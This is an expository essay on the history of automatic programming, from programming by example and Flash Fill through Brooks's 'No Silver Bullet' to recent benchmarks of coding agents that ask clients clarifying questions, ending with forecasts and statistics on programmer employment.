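Summers's method first works out a computation for each example. For the last example, A B, the computation takes the first item twice and then the second item twice. Next, the method finds tests that tell the inputs apart, such as whether the list is empty. Finally, it looks for a relation between one example and the next. Here, the output for A B is the first item twice, followed by the output for a list that contains only B. This relation gives a recursive program that returns an empty list if the input is empty, and otherwise returns the first item twice, followed by the result for the rest of the list.

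The method works here because each letter appears only once in the input, so each item in the output has only one possible source. Numbers are harder because the same result can have several explanations. If 2 and 2 give 4, the program might be adding, multiplying or always returning 4.

Rich and Waters showed the difficulty with their problem of reading numbers in base eight. In their examples, 132 became 90, 42 became 34 and 56 became 46, while 2.6, 380 and -17 all gave -1, which marks invalid input. A reader has to guess that the numbers are in base eight, and even then the examples don't show what to do with a plus sign, a letter or two numbers separated by a space. The user could add examples until nothing was in doubt, but a very long list is a clumsy specification. The system's builders could instead limit the programs it considers, but Rich and Waters thought this made the system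 "essentially a special kind of program generator".

Rich and Waters published a first version of their survey in 1988. A lecture note from the University of Texas at Austin summarises its verdict on examples as "sounds nice, but doesn't work". In the 1992 version, they wrote that programming by example "now appears to be of only theoretical interest", because the techniques did not scale up to programs of realistic complexity. They allowed that examples might be useful alongside another kind of specification, or in a narrow field where the possible programs were already highly restricted. Myers (1986), however, had reported "a renewed interest" in the technique in *What are Visual Programming, Programming by Example, and Program Visualization?*.

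The pessimistic forecast held up for large programs, but in 2013 Microsoft added programming by example to Excel as a feature called Flash Fill. Rich and Waters had underestimated how useful very small programs could be if millions of people needed them.

### How Flash Fill works

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) began with a study of Excel help forums. Many users were struggling to rearrange text, and they most often explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from untidy lines of data. An expert wrote a program that took the twelve characters after the first square bracket, but one line had no bracket. The expert's next program looked for the first hyphen, but failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, another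 hyphen and four more characters, and it worked on the whole spreadsheet. Such exchanges could take days, and Gulwani wanted software to do the expert's part in seconds.

The software searches for a program in a small language for handling text. Each program joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from the input. It marks where a copied piece starts and ends by counting characters from either end of the input or by using a description, such as "just before the first number". The language also has simple loops and conditions but no arithmetic. Gulwani left out some common ways of describing text patterns because they would have made the search too slow.

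Suppose a payroll clerk with a column of names types "Lee, A." next to "Ann Lee". At least five rules could produce the surname "Lee". A second example, "Santos, M." for "Maria J. Santos", eliminates four of them.

| Rule for the surname | Ann Lee | Maria J. Santos |
|---|---|---|
| Always write "Lee" | Lee | Lee |
| Copy the last three characters | Lee | tos |
| Copy from the fifth character on | Lee | a J. Santos |
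| Copy the second word | Lee | J |
| Copy the last word | Lee | Santos |

The system has to keep track of every program that fits. An output of 30 characters can be cut into pieces in about 537 million ways, and several rules might produce each piece. But the output contains only 465 stretches of consecutive characters. The system finds the rules for each stretch once and stores them in a graph, with a point for each position in the output and an arrow for each stretch. Every path along the arrows from the beginning of the output to the end is a way of building it. The system saves more space by storing the start and end of a copied part separately, so ten descriptions of the start and ten of the end represent a hundred rules.

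When the clerk types the second example, the system builds another graph and intersects the two, keeping only the programs that appear in both. This still leaves some choices, such as whether the initial is the first character of the name or its first capital letter. These differ only if a name begins with a lowercase letter.

The system therefore ranks the remaining programs. It favors programs that have fewer pieces, copy text instead of inserting fixed text, and locate positions by description instead of by count. Gulwani admitted that some of these preferences were subjective. His prototype, an Excel add-in, also ran the remaining programs on every row and highlighted the cells where their results differed. After the first example, "second word" and "last word" give different results for Maria J. Santos, so the clerk would know to check that cell.

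Real lists are messier. One that the Excel team gave Gulwani included "Dr. Eran Yahav" and "Bill Gates, Sr.", which the clerk's program would turn into "Yahav, D." and "Sr, B." If no single rule fits all the examples, the system sorts them into groups and looks for a condition that separates the groups. For the surname, it can learn to take the word before the comma if there is one, and otherwise the last word. For the initial, it can use the first word not followed by a dot.

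Gulwani tested the prototype on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team, and it took less than a tenth of a second on average. One round of examples was usually enough if the user began with an example of each format in the data, and no problem took more than four rounds. The tool eventually found a correct program for every problem that its language could express. This is less impressive than it sounds because Gulwani had designed the language after studying the same kind of forum. He also found several problems that the language could not express, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

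A program can fill a column with correct values and still be wrong. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures", and the tool filled in the right numbers. Its program identified those pages by the six slashes in their addresses, which no other address had. That was good enough for the colleague, who needed only that week's total, but the program would fail as soon as a page elsewhere on the site had six slashes in its address.

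### Filling holes and searching for short programs

In 2006, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues presented Sketch, a tool for people who could already program. The programmer writes most of a program, leaving holes for the details that are easy to get wrong, and supplies a simple version that gives the right answers, perhaps slowly. Sketch then fills the holes so that the two versions agree.

Suppose the mail-order firm packs five items to a box and wants to know how many boxes an order of A items needs. The simple version divides A by 5 and adds a box if any items are left over. The programmer suspects that a shorter formula would do, but can't remember the number in it:

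    BOXES = (A + ??) / 5

The division drops any remainder. Sketch could fill the hole like this.

1. It starts with a single input, say A = 5, which needs one box. Any number from 0 to 4 gives the right answer, and the solver picks 0.
2. A checker looks for an input where the formula and the simple version disagree. It finds A = 6, for which the formula gives one box instead of two.
3. The solver now has to satisfy both inputs. Six items require a number from 4 to 8, so only 4 is left.
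4. The checker finds no more disagreements, and the formula is (A + 4) / 5.

The inputs the checker finds are called counterexamples. They make the search much faster because each one can eliminate many candidates. Sketch checked inputs only up to a fixed size, so its guarantee was weaker than a proof covering every input. Even so, in about an hour it produced the most complex part of an efficient program for AES, a standard encryption method.

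A superoptimizer takes a short, complete piece of machine code and searches for the fastest sequence of instructions that does the same thing. Massalin, who introduced the term in 1987, tried all sequences in order of length, using shortness as a rough guide to speed. One task was to find the sign of a number X, returning 1 if X is positive, 0 if it is zero and -1 if it is negative. The obvious program tests X and jumps to different instructions depending on the result. Massalin's superoptimizer found a four-instruction program with no jumps. This program uses the carry, a bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows, and a second register, Y, which can start with any value.

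| Instruction | X = 5 | X = 0 | X = -3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add X to itself | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Subtract Y and the carry from Y | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = -1 |
| Subtract X and the carry from zero | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Add Y and the carry to Y | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Y = -1 |

Few programmers would think of this, but an exhaustive search can find it. Longer sequences are harder to search for because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length, as it does in the search for proofs. Nearly all sequences fail on the first few test inputs, so checking them is quick, and Massalin inspected the ones that passed by hand. In 1992 Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner used the same approach to find short sequences for the GNU C compiler. Programmers who used that compiler benefited without running a superoptimizer themselves.

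All three techniques worked in a small language or on a small part of a program, and they could check a candidate quickly. Correct results were also easy to define. The clerk can spot a wrong name by looking down a column. Users of Sketch and superoptimizers couldn't judge the output so easily, but they already had a program that gave the right answers, and a computer could compare the new program with it. Such a program is rarely available in ordinary software development, because a company usually commissions a program when it doesn't already have one.

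### Language models and the older solvers

Flash Fill's small language made it fast but limited what it could do. It has no information that NY stands for New York, for example, whereas a language model can write a Python program that includes the names of the states. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, found that the models of the time were poor at programming by example without further training on such problems. On a hard set of text problems, a model with this training solved 82 percent, compared with 33 percent for Flash Fill. The model needed tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, which took a few minutes. On an easier measure, which counted a problem as solved if any generated program was correct, the model scored 88 percent and Flash Fill++, a later system in the same family as Flash Fill, scored 100 percent.

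In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o examples of how to rearrange tables. Its average accuracy was 80 percent, with credit for partly correct rows, while two older tools, Foofah and Microsoft's Prose, scored 57 and 47 percent. Each older tool did well on the problems its own makers had collected and worse on the other's. GPT-4o was more consistent, but it often went wrong when the examples were ambiguous, even where a human engineer might have understood them. The best results came from trying an older tool first and using GPT-4o only if that failed.

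Older methods have remained more competitive on more formal problems. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared specialised solvers with GPT-5 on four kinds of program synthesis. The solvers roughly matched or beat GPT-5 on all four, and were faster despite running on much less powerful hardware. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem and is no longer among the strongest models, so the accuracy result may already be out of date, though the solvers' speed advantage will probably last longer.

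Researchers also combine the two approaches more closely. *ReaComp* (2026) used a language model's reasoning to build solvers for text problems, which then ran without the model. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) used a model to guide a solver's search.

Flash Fill was still in Excel in 2025, according to *Formula by Example*, a guide from ICAEW, the British accountants' institute. The guide describes its automatic suggestions as "a bit erratic". Flash Fill also produces fixed text, so correcting a name doesn't update the initials taken from it. Microsoft developed a newer feature, also called Formula by Example, to get around this. The user types results as before, and by the third row Excel uses AI to suggest a formula, as ICAEW explained in early 2026. Excel users can also describe a task in ordinary language to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

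The ambiguity that troubled Rich and Waters remains a problem. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool for teachers who review AI-written feedback on students' programs. When a teacher corrects the feedback on one program, the tool tries to infer a rule for which other programs need the same correction. One correction shows what should change but not when, and no solver can check the answer, so the teacher has to check where the proposed rule would apply.

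## Why specifying a program stayed hard

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and gives a synthesis system the specification "the output is in order, smallest first". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. It is also fast, so a system that prefers efficient programs might well choose it.

The table adds conditions one at a time, and shows a wrong output that still gets through when the input is 3, 1, 3.

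| Condition added | A wrong output that still gets through |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | (empty) |
| Every number in the input is also in the output | 1, 2, 3 |
| The output has no numbers that the input lacks | 1, 3 |
| Each number occurs equally often in both | None |

The last condition makes the two before it unnecessary, though many people would need a few tries to find it. They would find it eventually, because everyone agrees what sorting numbers means and can recognise a wrong output.

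Suppose the mail-order firm wants its order program to follow the rule "refund the delivery charge if an order arrives late". Half of the items in an order may arrive on time and the rest a week later. The driver may have come on the promised day and found nobody at home, or the customer may have changed the address after ordering. Nobody at the firm has decided what should happen in these cases, so they can't be settled by logic. The sales manager may want to be more generous than the accountant, and there is no right answer for the program to give until they agree.

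By the 1980s several researchers had concluded that deciding and stating what a program should do was the main obstacle to automatic programming.

### Why the specification can't come first

In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) described a compiler for specifications as only one part of automatic programming. Someone also has to obtain the specification and check that it matches what the user intended. A theorem prover can't help with this check because it can only compare a program with the specification it is given. People have to do it, which is why the Air Force's software assistant had tools for simulating and paraphrasing specifications.

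Many people in the field thought a team should finish the specification before starting the implementation. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons why this can't work. First, limits on the available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, the mail-order firm may want its website to show exactly how many of each item are in stock, and then learn that its warehouses report only once an hour. Second, an implementation choice can suggest a new requirement. If the programmers use an existing search routine that happens to tolerate misspellings, the firm may decide it wants all its searches to do the same.

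David Parnas came to a similar view through a US Navy project, begun in 1977, to rebuild an existing real-time program using the methods that academics recommended. It was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. Parnas reported that his team could write complete and precise requirements, but that the hard part was making the decisions that went into them. People often couldn't make these decisions until they had a working system to try. The decisions were easy only for those who had built a similar system before.

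When Parnas wrote about the missile shield in 1985, nobody had built anything like it or had the information to write a trustworthy specification for it. Even a perfect automatic programming system would have been useless for the shield, because it would have had no such specification to start from. The mail-order firm is in a much better position, since many people have built order systems.

### Rich and Waters on requirements

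In 1988 Rich and Waters listed myths behind the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, and several of them concern the brief requirement the system is supposed to work from.

An automatic programming system needs knowledge of the application. Rich and Waters illustrated this by describing how a large company gets a new accounting system. A manager with a rough idea of accounting writes a short, vague request, and an accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement in the language of accountants. A systems analyst, who has to understand both accounting and programming, translates this into a specification for the programmers. Even the programmers need to know a little accounting, or the system is unlikely to work. A person who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with one who knows nothing about accounting. The manager's request can be short only because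 the accounting expert knows enough to fill in what it leaves out.

Another myth is that requirements can be complete. A withdrawal from a cash machine is easy to describe: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and takes the money. But this description omits what the machine compares the password with, who protects that information from the bank's own staff, and what the machine should do about a tampered card. A complete requirement would also have to cover the layout of every screen and every error in the machine, the central computer and the lines between them.

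People often compare a requirement to a legal contract, and Rich and Waters thought this comparison undermined the myth. Contracts work only if both sides act in good faith, because there is no practical limit to what one would have to write down to constrain an adversary. The program that returns an empty list satisfies its requirement the way an adversary would satisfy a contract. Rich and Waters wanted an automatic programming system to make reasonable assumptions about what the user had left out, and to explain them so that the user could correct them.

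Rich and Waters also rejected the idea that programming consists of one step by the user and one by the machine. Users start with a vague idea, change their minds when they see a first version, and want advice, such as that a slightly looser requirement would allow a much faster program. They would have to write the input to such a system carefully, debug it and maintain it for years, so Rich and Waters expected them to become programmers. Their example was spreadsheets, which people had welcomed as a way to avoid programming, though complicated ones need much the same maintenance as programs.

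### Brooks's arithmetic

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made the best-known version of the argument in *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones, using "accidental" to mean incidental, as Aristotle did, rather than happening by chance. The essential work is to devise the concepts in a program and how they fit together, such as which customers get a refund and what happens to their orders. The accidental work is to express this in a programming language and make it run within the limits of the machine.

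Brooks calculated the most that better tools could speed up programming. If a share *a* of the effort is accidental, a tool that removes all of it leaves 1 − *a* of the effort, so the work goes at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

| Accidental share of the effort | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |

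A tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the effort is accidental, and Brooks thought the conceptual work already took most of the time. He applied the same reasoning to high-level languages, which most observers credited with making programmers at least five times as productive. That gain implies that at least 80 percent of the work in assembly language had been accidental. Because high-level languages had already removed that work, later languages had less left to remove.

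Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. He made no exception for artificial intelligence, because he thought the hard thing about software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He accepted that automatic programming worked in a few fields, such as sorting and some differential equations. In these fields, a few numbers describe each problem, people already know many ways to solve it, and there are explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software.

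Proofs of correctness wouldn't help much either, because they only show that a program meets its specification, and much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification. Brooks went further than Rich and Waters, arguing that clients usually don't know which questions need answers. He thought it impossible for a client, even with an engineer's help, to specify a modern program exactly before trying some versions of it. So he recommended building quick prototypes, which do the main job but skip the exceptions, and then growing the program a piece at a time. His most radical advice was to buy software instead of building it, so that many customers share the cost of one set of decisions.

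### Testing the argument

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the size of the accidental share, which nobody had measured. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, Brooks (1995) called his figure of "about half or less" an opinion and agreed that measurement could in principle settle the matter. He added that none of his critics had put the share as high as nine-tenths.

Surveys of how programmers spend their time, like the one by Ready Systems, don't show how much of the work is accidental and how much is essential, because they divide a project into stages such as coding and maintenance, and a single stage can contain both. Fixing a bug is accidental work if the programmer mishandled the computer's memory, but essential if nobody had thought about what to do with a late order.

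David Harel, who had invented an elaborate form of the state diagram, published the most careful reply in 1992. He thought Brooks and Parnas were far too pessimistic, and that Brooks had made things look worse by judging each technique alone and looking only ten years ahead. He asked readers to imagine the same essay in 1952, when programmers were struggling with what he called small one-person programs. It would have found no silver bullet either, yet over the next decades such programs became at least ten times easier to write.

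Brooks answered that nobody could have written the essay in 1952, because accidental work plainly dominated then. He also disputed the history, pointing out that a team of about eight had written a complex program to process the 1950 census on a Univac, and that General Electric had a payroll system of more than 80,000 words by 1956. He defended the ten-year period because the people selling the techniques had promised quick results, and he said a tenfold gain over forty years would hardly be magical.

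Brooks had the stronger argument about the arithmetic, but Harel's example points to a real difficulty. The line between essential and accidental work is clear only after a machine has taken over the accidental part. A COBOL programmer in 1965 who worked out how to find the March sales in a large file was designing an algorithm, and might reasonably have called this work essential. After SQL, the database handled that detail. An estimate of the essential share may therefore include work that looks essential only because no machine can do it yet.

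Harel also believed that the right diagrams improve how engineers think, and he proposed a modelling method called the Vanilla Framework. Brooks agreed that modelling addresses the essential difficulty of building software and hoped the method would be revolutionary. The evidence for diagrams was poor at the time, as Jones's figures on analysts' drawing tools had shown, but Harel's diagrams had more exact meanings than most.

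The ten-year forecast held up well. Nine years later, the improvements people reported to Brooks were threefold or fivefold, and mostly came from many techniques combined. He had expected all the innovations of 1986 to add up to a tenfold gain, but by 1995 he thought this was too optimistic.

The forecast for later decades also assumes that machines can speed up only the expression of a design. Suppose half of the effort is accidental and a machine removes it, which doubles the speed. If the machine also makes the essential half go five times as fast, the total gain is tenfold. Brooks thought the essential work could be improved, and he recommended prototypes for that reason, but he didn't expect a machine to do much of it.

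### What language models change

Rich and Waters wrote in 1992 that conversation in natural language was far beyond the abilities of artificial intelligence. People now routinely give language models requests in ordinary language. A model asked to "sort this list" will not return an empty one, because it has learned from vast numbers of examples what people mean by sorting. It also has knowledge of accounting, shipping and most other fields in which people write software, which is roughly what Rich and Waters had thought superhuman. If the user doesn't like the result, the model revises it.

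Researchers had long wanted this. *Informality in Program Specifications* (Balzer, 1977) described a prototype that accepted partial, informal descriptions from users and used the context to complete them. The prototype had produced some results on a few examples.

*Automated Software Engineering Myth*, teaching material from Aalto University, repeats the list from 1988 and maintains that full automation is still a myth, even with language models. Its reasons are that programming is not purely serial and that useful software requires an understanding of the customer's field. The second reason is weaker than it used to be, because language models can supply a good deal of general knowledge about accounting, for example, though not how a particular firm's accountants handle a half-delivered order.

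When a model fills a gap in a specification, it makes a decision for the user. This is welcome for the colour of a button, but a firm may not notice a decision about refunds until it has paid out several thousand of them, so it matters a great deal whether the user is consulted first.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real problems reported in open-source Python programs. They had a language model shorten each report, mostly by removing code and error messages. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user to question. The agents generally didn't ask questions unless instructed to. When the researchers made questions compulsory, the agents solved up to 74 percent more problems than they had with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with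 full reports, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own. The simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, which many real users couldn't do, but Claude Sonnet 4 obtained this information in only about 12 percent of cases.

These models are now old, but knowing when to ask has remained a problem. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT instead has a model write several programs from the same request and asks about differences in their behavior. If one program refunds the delivery charge on a half-late order and another doesn't, the user should probably decide. But programs often differ in ways nobody cares about, so ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* adds a step to filter these out, and did better than the earlier methods with all four agents in its tests.

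### Agents working for a client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a more demanding test, with 100 tasks built from software projects on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each earned a freelancer at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client without limit, and must then build the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 of the 100 tasks.

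Li and colleagues also ran two of the weaker models with no client to question and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Tasks passed out of 100 | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 tasks when the requirements were incomplete and 25 when they were complete. Most of its failures were therefore due to missing information rather than an inability to write the program, much as Brooks would have predicted. By asking questions, it recovered 43 of the 69 tasks that made up the difference.

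The first column probably exaggerates the harm of not asking questions. The tests work only if the program starts in a specific way and its input and output take a specific form. An agent without a client has to guess some of these details, whereas a real client might accept a different choice or ask for a quick change.

The agents also sometimes misunderstood what the client had told them. After the questioning, Li and colleagues asked each agent to explain the requirements. Depending on the model, the agent got 2.8 to 6.4 percent of them wrong even though the client had fully disclosed them.

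Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, found a larger problem of this kind. They wrote a full description of what each of 480 open-source projects did, then cut it to a vague request about a twenty-fifth as long. Agents could ask up to 16 questions before and during the work. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2 percent of the test cases. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74 percent of the hidden requirements, compared with 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, but passed slightly fewer tests.

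On 50 of the smaller projects, the researchers then added every available answer to the short request, so the agent had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full description, which gave nearly the same information in one organised document instead of as separate answers. Writing a clear specification still seems to help, even when it is written for a language model.

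### Requirements that nobody has decided

In all three benchmarks, the simulated user or client already has the answers. This makes scoring possible but leaves out the case Parnas and Brooks thought hardest, in which the client doesn't know them yet. When a real Upwork client had changed a requirement, Li and colleagues kept only the final version. Their records of the original conversations suggest that clients did work some things out along the way. Of the requirements missing from the first request that came up later, about 31 percent on average appeared after the first quarter of the conversation. But some of these clients may have forgotten to mention something earlier, and the records don't show when the programming began.

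Language models can help with undecided requirements. Brooks's client did not know which questions needed answers, but an agent can now ask whether a customer gets a refund when half an order arrives late, before anyone at the firm has thought of it. It can also list what other shops do and point out that one option will cost more. This is essential work in Brooks's sense, so his argument no longer holds if it means that machines can speed up only the expression of a design. But the agent can't make the sales manager and the accountant agree, just as a CASE tool couldn't make ChemCo's business units share their customer data.

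Models also make prototypes much faster to build. Suppose the firm needs to try three versions of its order system before it knows what it wants. Each version takes programmers 20 working days to build, and the staff need 5 days to try it out and argue about it, so the whole process takes 75 days. If an agent builds each version in a day, the process takes 18 days, about four times as fast. Even if the agent builds each version instantly, the process still takes 15 days, so it can't get more than five times as fast unless the staff also decide faster.

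## What happened to programmers' jobs

If an agent can build a mail-order firm's order system in a day instead of a month, the firm may need fewer programmers, or it may commission software it couldn't afford before. Most forecasters expected the number of programmers to fall.

### Forecasts that the occupation would disappear

The best-known forecast is Herbert Simon's. In *Learn the Language of Software*, a 2025 letter urging people to keep learning to code, the AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes Simon as writing in the 1960s that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become "all-powerful". The words Ng quotes give no date for the extinction. Simon seems to be responding to a fear described in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003), a history of programmers in American companies. Many managers of the time saw computer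 specialists as a threat to their own position.

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" they would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. But Langlois (2002) points out in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon didn't conclude that people would have no work. Simon thought jobs would depend on comparative advantage, with people doing the work where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

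The same reasoning applies to programmers. If a machine were a thousand times faster than programmers at writing code but only ten times faster at finding out which refunds the sales manager wants to give, programmers would end up spending their time finding out what the sales manager wants. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that there would be as many of these jobs as before, or that they would pay as well.

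*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), whose author teaches in a computer science department, describes two forecasts from the 1980s. In 1981 a small British company released The Last One, which wrote BASIC programs from choices the user made in menus. Its creator meant literally that it would be the last program anyone needed to write. On 4 September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". Ezra Ben-Kochav, a specialist, told Maariv that fourth-generation languages and application generators required far less professional knowledge and halved a project's development time. Citing American studies, he also said that fewer students were choosing computer science because demand for people in the field was shrinking.

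Edward Yourdon, a consultant known for his software design methods, published *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* in 1992. *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes his central claim that American programmers were about to "share the fate of the dodo bird", with massive unemployment by the end of the decade. Yourdon blamed foreign competition, which had already put American car workers out of work. He rejected two popular explanations, that new computers would end the need for programming and that users would write their own programs. *Rise & Resurrection of the American Programmer*, SEGV's 1999 review of Yourdon's next book on the subject, summarises his premise that North American programmers cost more, produced less and wrote worse software than programmers elsewhere.

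By the late 1990s American employers couldn't find enough programmers. This was partly because many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year and had to be repaired before 2000, but the shortage continued after the repairs. Yourdon had by the late 1990s revisited the claims of his 1992 book in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer*. Rosenblatt (1997), in *Death March author Ed Yourdon admits he was wrong*, credited him for this but argued that some of the assumptions had never been true. In Rosenblatt's admittedly cynical summary, Yourdon had treated programmers as mechanical craftsmen who carried out other people's designs, so a company could hire them in any country, whether or not they communicated well with its staff.

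Yourdon returned to the subject in 2004 with his book *Outsource*, which Datamation introduced by saying that "things have changed" since the boom. The same year, in *The Extinction of the Programming Species*, Goff compared programmers in every country to blacksmiths and expected them to become just as extinct "in relatively short order". These forecasts followed the job market rather closely. Yourdon was gloomy after the recession of 1990–91, cheerful during the internet boom, and worried again after the crash.

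### How many programmers there were

In 1945 nobody worked as a computer programmer. By 1967, ten years after FORTRAN came out, the United States had at least 100,000 programmers, according to Ensmenger, and industry observers thought it needed 50,000 more immediately. Fortune magazine wrote that year that programming had probably become the country's highest-paid technological occupation.

For later years, *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* gives figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts "computer programmers" and "software developers" separately.

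| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | at least 100,000 | not counted separately | at least 100,000 |
| 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 | about 1.4 million |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1.71 million | about 2.1 million |
| 2024 | 121,200 | about 1.7 million | about 1.8 million |

The 2024 figures can't be compared with those for 2000 and 2019, which come from a survey of households and cover full-time employees. The BLS then reclassified these occupations and ended the old series for developers, and the 2024 figures come from a different count of jobs. So the table doesn't show that 300,000 programming jobs disappeared in five years, or that the number of developers stopped growing.

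The earlier rows are rough too, but the growth is far larger than any likely error. The total rose about fourteenfold from 1967 to 2000, or about 8 percent a year, while companies were buying most of the tools that were supposed to make programmers unnecessary. From 2000 to 2019 it rose about 2 percent a year, still faster than American employment as a whole.

Employment figures can support opposite conclusions, depending on which of the two occupations is counted. The number of jobs for "computer programmers" fell 39 percent between 2000 and 2019, and Fortune reported that the 2024 figure was the lowest since 1980. The number of "software developers" more than doubled.

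In these statistics, a programmer writes code to someone else's design, while a developer works out what the software should do, designs it and builds it. Hopper's committee drew much the same line between programming and coding, but the "programmer" in the statistics corresponds to the committee's coder. According to Ensmenger, the division hadn't worked well even in the 1940s, because coders often had to go back to the analysis to finish their part, and most companies stopped distinguishing between programmers and coders during the 1950s.

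*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* concludes that the work moved up a level, from writing code to deciding what to build, and that each wave of forecasts was right about the narrow job but wrong about the broad one. This is probably true of much of the change. But a company can also retitle its programmers as developers without changing their work, and the counts don't show how often this happened. Adding the two occupations together is therefore the safer way to test a forecast that programmers would disappear. Yourdon's forecast, which had a deadline, failed badly.

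### Why cheaper programming can create jobs

Ben-Kochav expected programmers to have less work if projects took half as long. Whether this happens depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1 percent fall in price raises the amount people buy by about 1.5 percent.

Suppose programmers become *k* times as productive and the price of software falls in proportion, to 1/*k* of what it was. If the elasticity is the same at every price, buyers now want *k*^*e* times as much software. Each programmer produces *k* times as much, so the number of programmers changes by this factor:

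    k^e / k = k^(e−1)

If 100 programmers write 100 programs a year and a tool makes them three times as productive, the effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, buyers want about 520 programs at the lower price. Each programmer now writes three a year, so it takes about 173 programmers, 1.7 times as many as before. If *e* is 0.6, buyers want only about 193 programs, which take about 64 programmers. If *e* is 1, the number of jobs stays the same.

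As in Brooks's arithmetic, what matters is how much faster the whole project gets. In 1965 Willis Ware, an industry analyst quoted by Ensmenger, estimated that analyzing and defining the problem took half or more of a project's hours. A tool that triples the speed of the remaining work therefore makes the project at most 1.5 times as fast. *Do programmers have a future?* (Lerner 2026) considers the possibility of a much larger gain, in which AI lets one programmer do the work of ten. The effect on jobs depends more on the elasticity when the gain is larger.

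| Gain in productivity | Jobs if *e* = 0.6 | Jobs if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.85 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 3 times | 0.64 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| 10 times | 0.40 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

The formula depends on strong assumptions. The price falls in full proportion to the productivity gain only if programmers' pay is the main cost, their wages don't change, and competition forces companies to pass on the savings. If companies keep the savings as profit, buyers have no reason to order more, and a threefold gain leaves a third of the jobs. The elasticity may also shrink as people get the programs they want most. The formula also treats programmers as interchangeable, so it can't describe a market in which beginners lose jobs while experienced people gain them.

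It also assumes that only price affects how much software people want, which was untrue in the past. According to Ensmenger, computer memory and speed each grew about tenfold in the first half of the 1960s, an effective improvement of almost a hundredfold. Companies then used computers for more and larger applications, which needed more and larger programs. Later, the personal computer, the web and the mobile phone created demand for software that had not existed in 1965. Programmers also had to maintain all this software, as the year 2000 repairs showed.

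For this reason, the historical growth in programming jobs doesn't prove that demand is elastic. In the example with an elasticity of 0.6, the tool alone reduces the number of programmers needed from 100 to 64. If new uses meanwhile triple the amount of software people want at any given price, employers need 193 programmers. An observer would see employment nearly double and might credit the tool, even though the tool alone would have cut employment by about a third. Anyone who expects AI coding to create jobs because earlier tools seemed to do so is also assuming that new uses for software will keep appearing.

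### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 the job market for programmers had turned bad, at least for beginners. Lerner, who has worked in the industry for more than thirty years, wrote in November that earlier slumps typically left people without work for weeks or months. Now he was meeting many people, especially young ones, who had been looking for a year or more and had applied for hundreds of jobs. Enrolment in computer science had also dropped sharply. Ben-Kochav had reported a similar drop in 1987.

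*We are all Product Engineers now*, an essay published in September 2026, cites a Stanford University study that compared young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI with their peers in less exposed ones. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier, and it came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on written knowledge, while experienced workers gained ground in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

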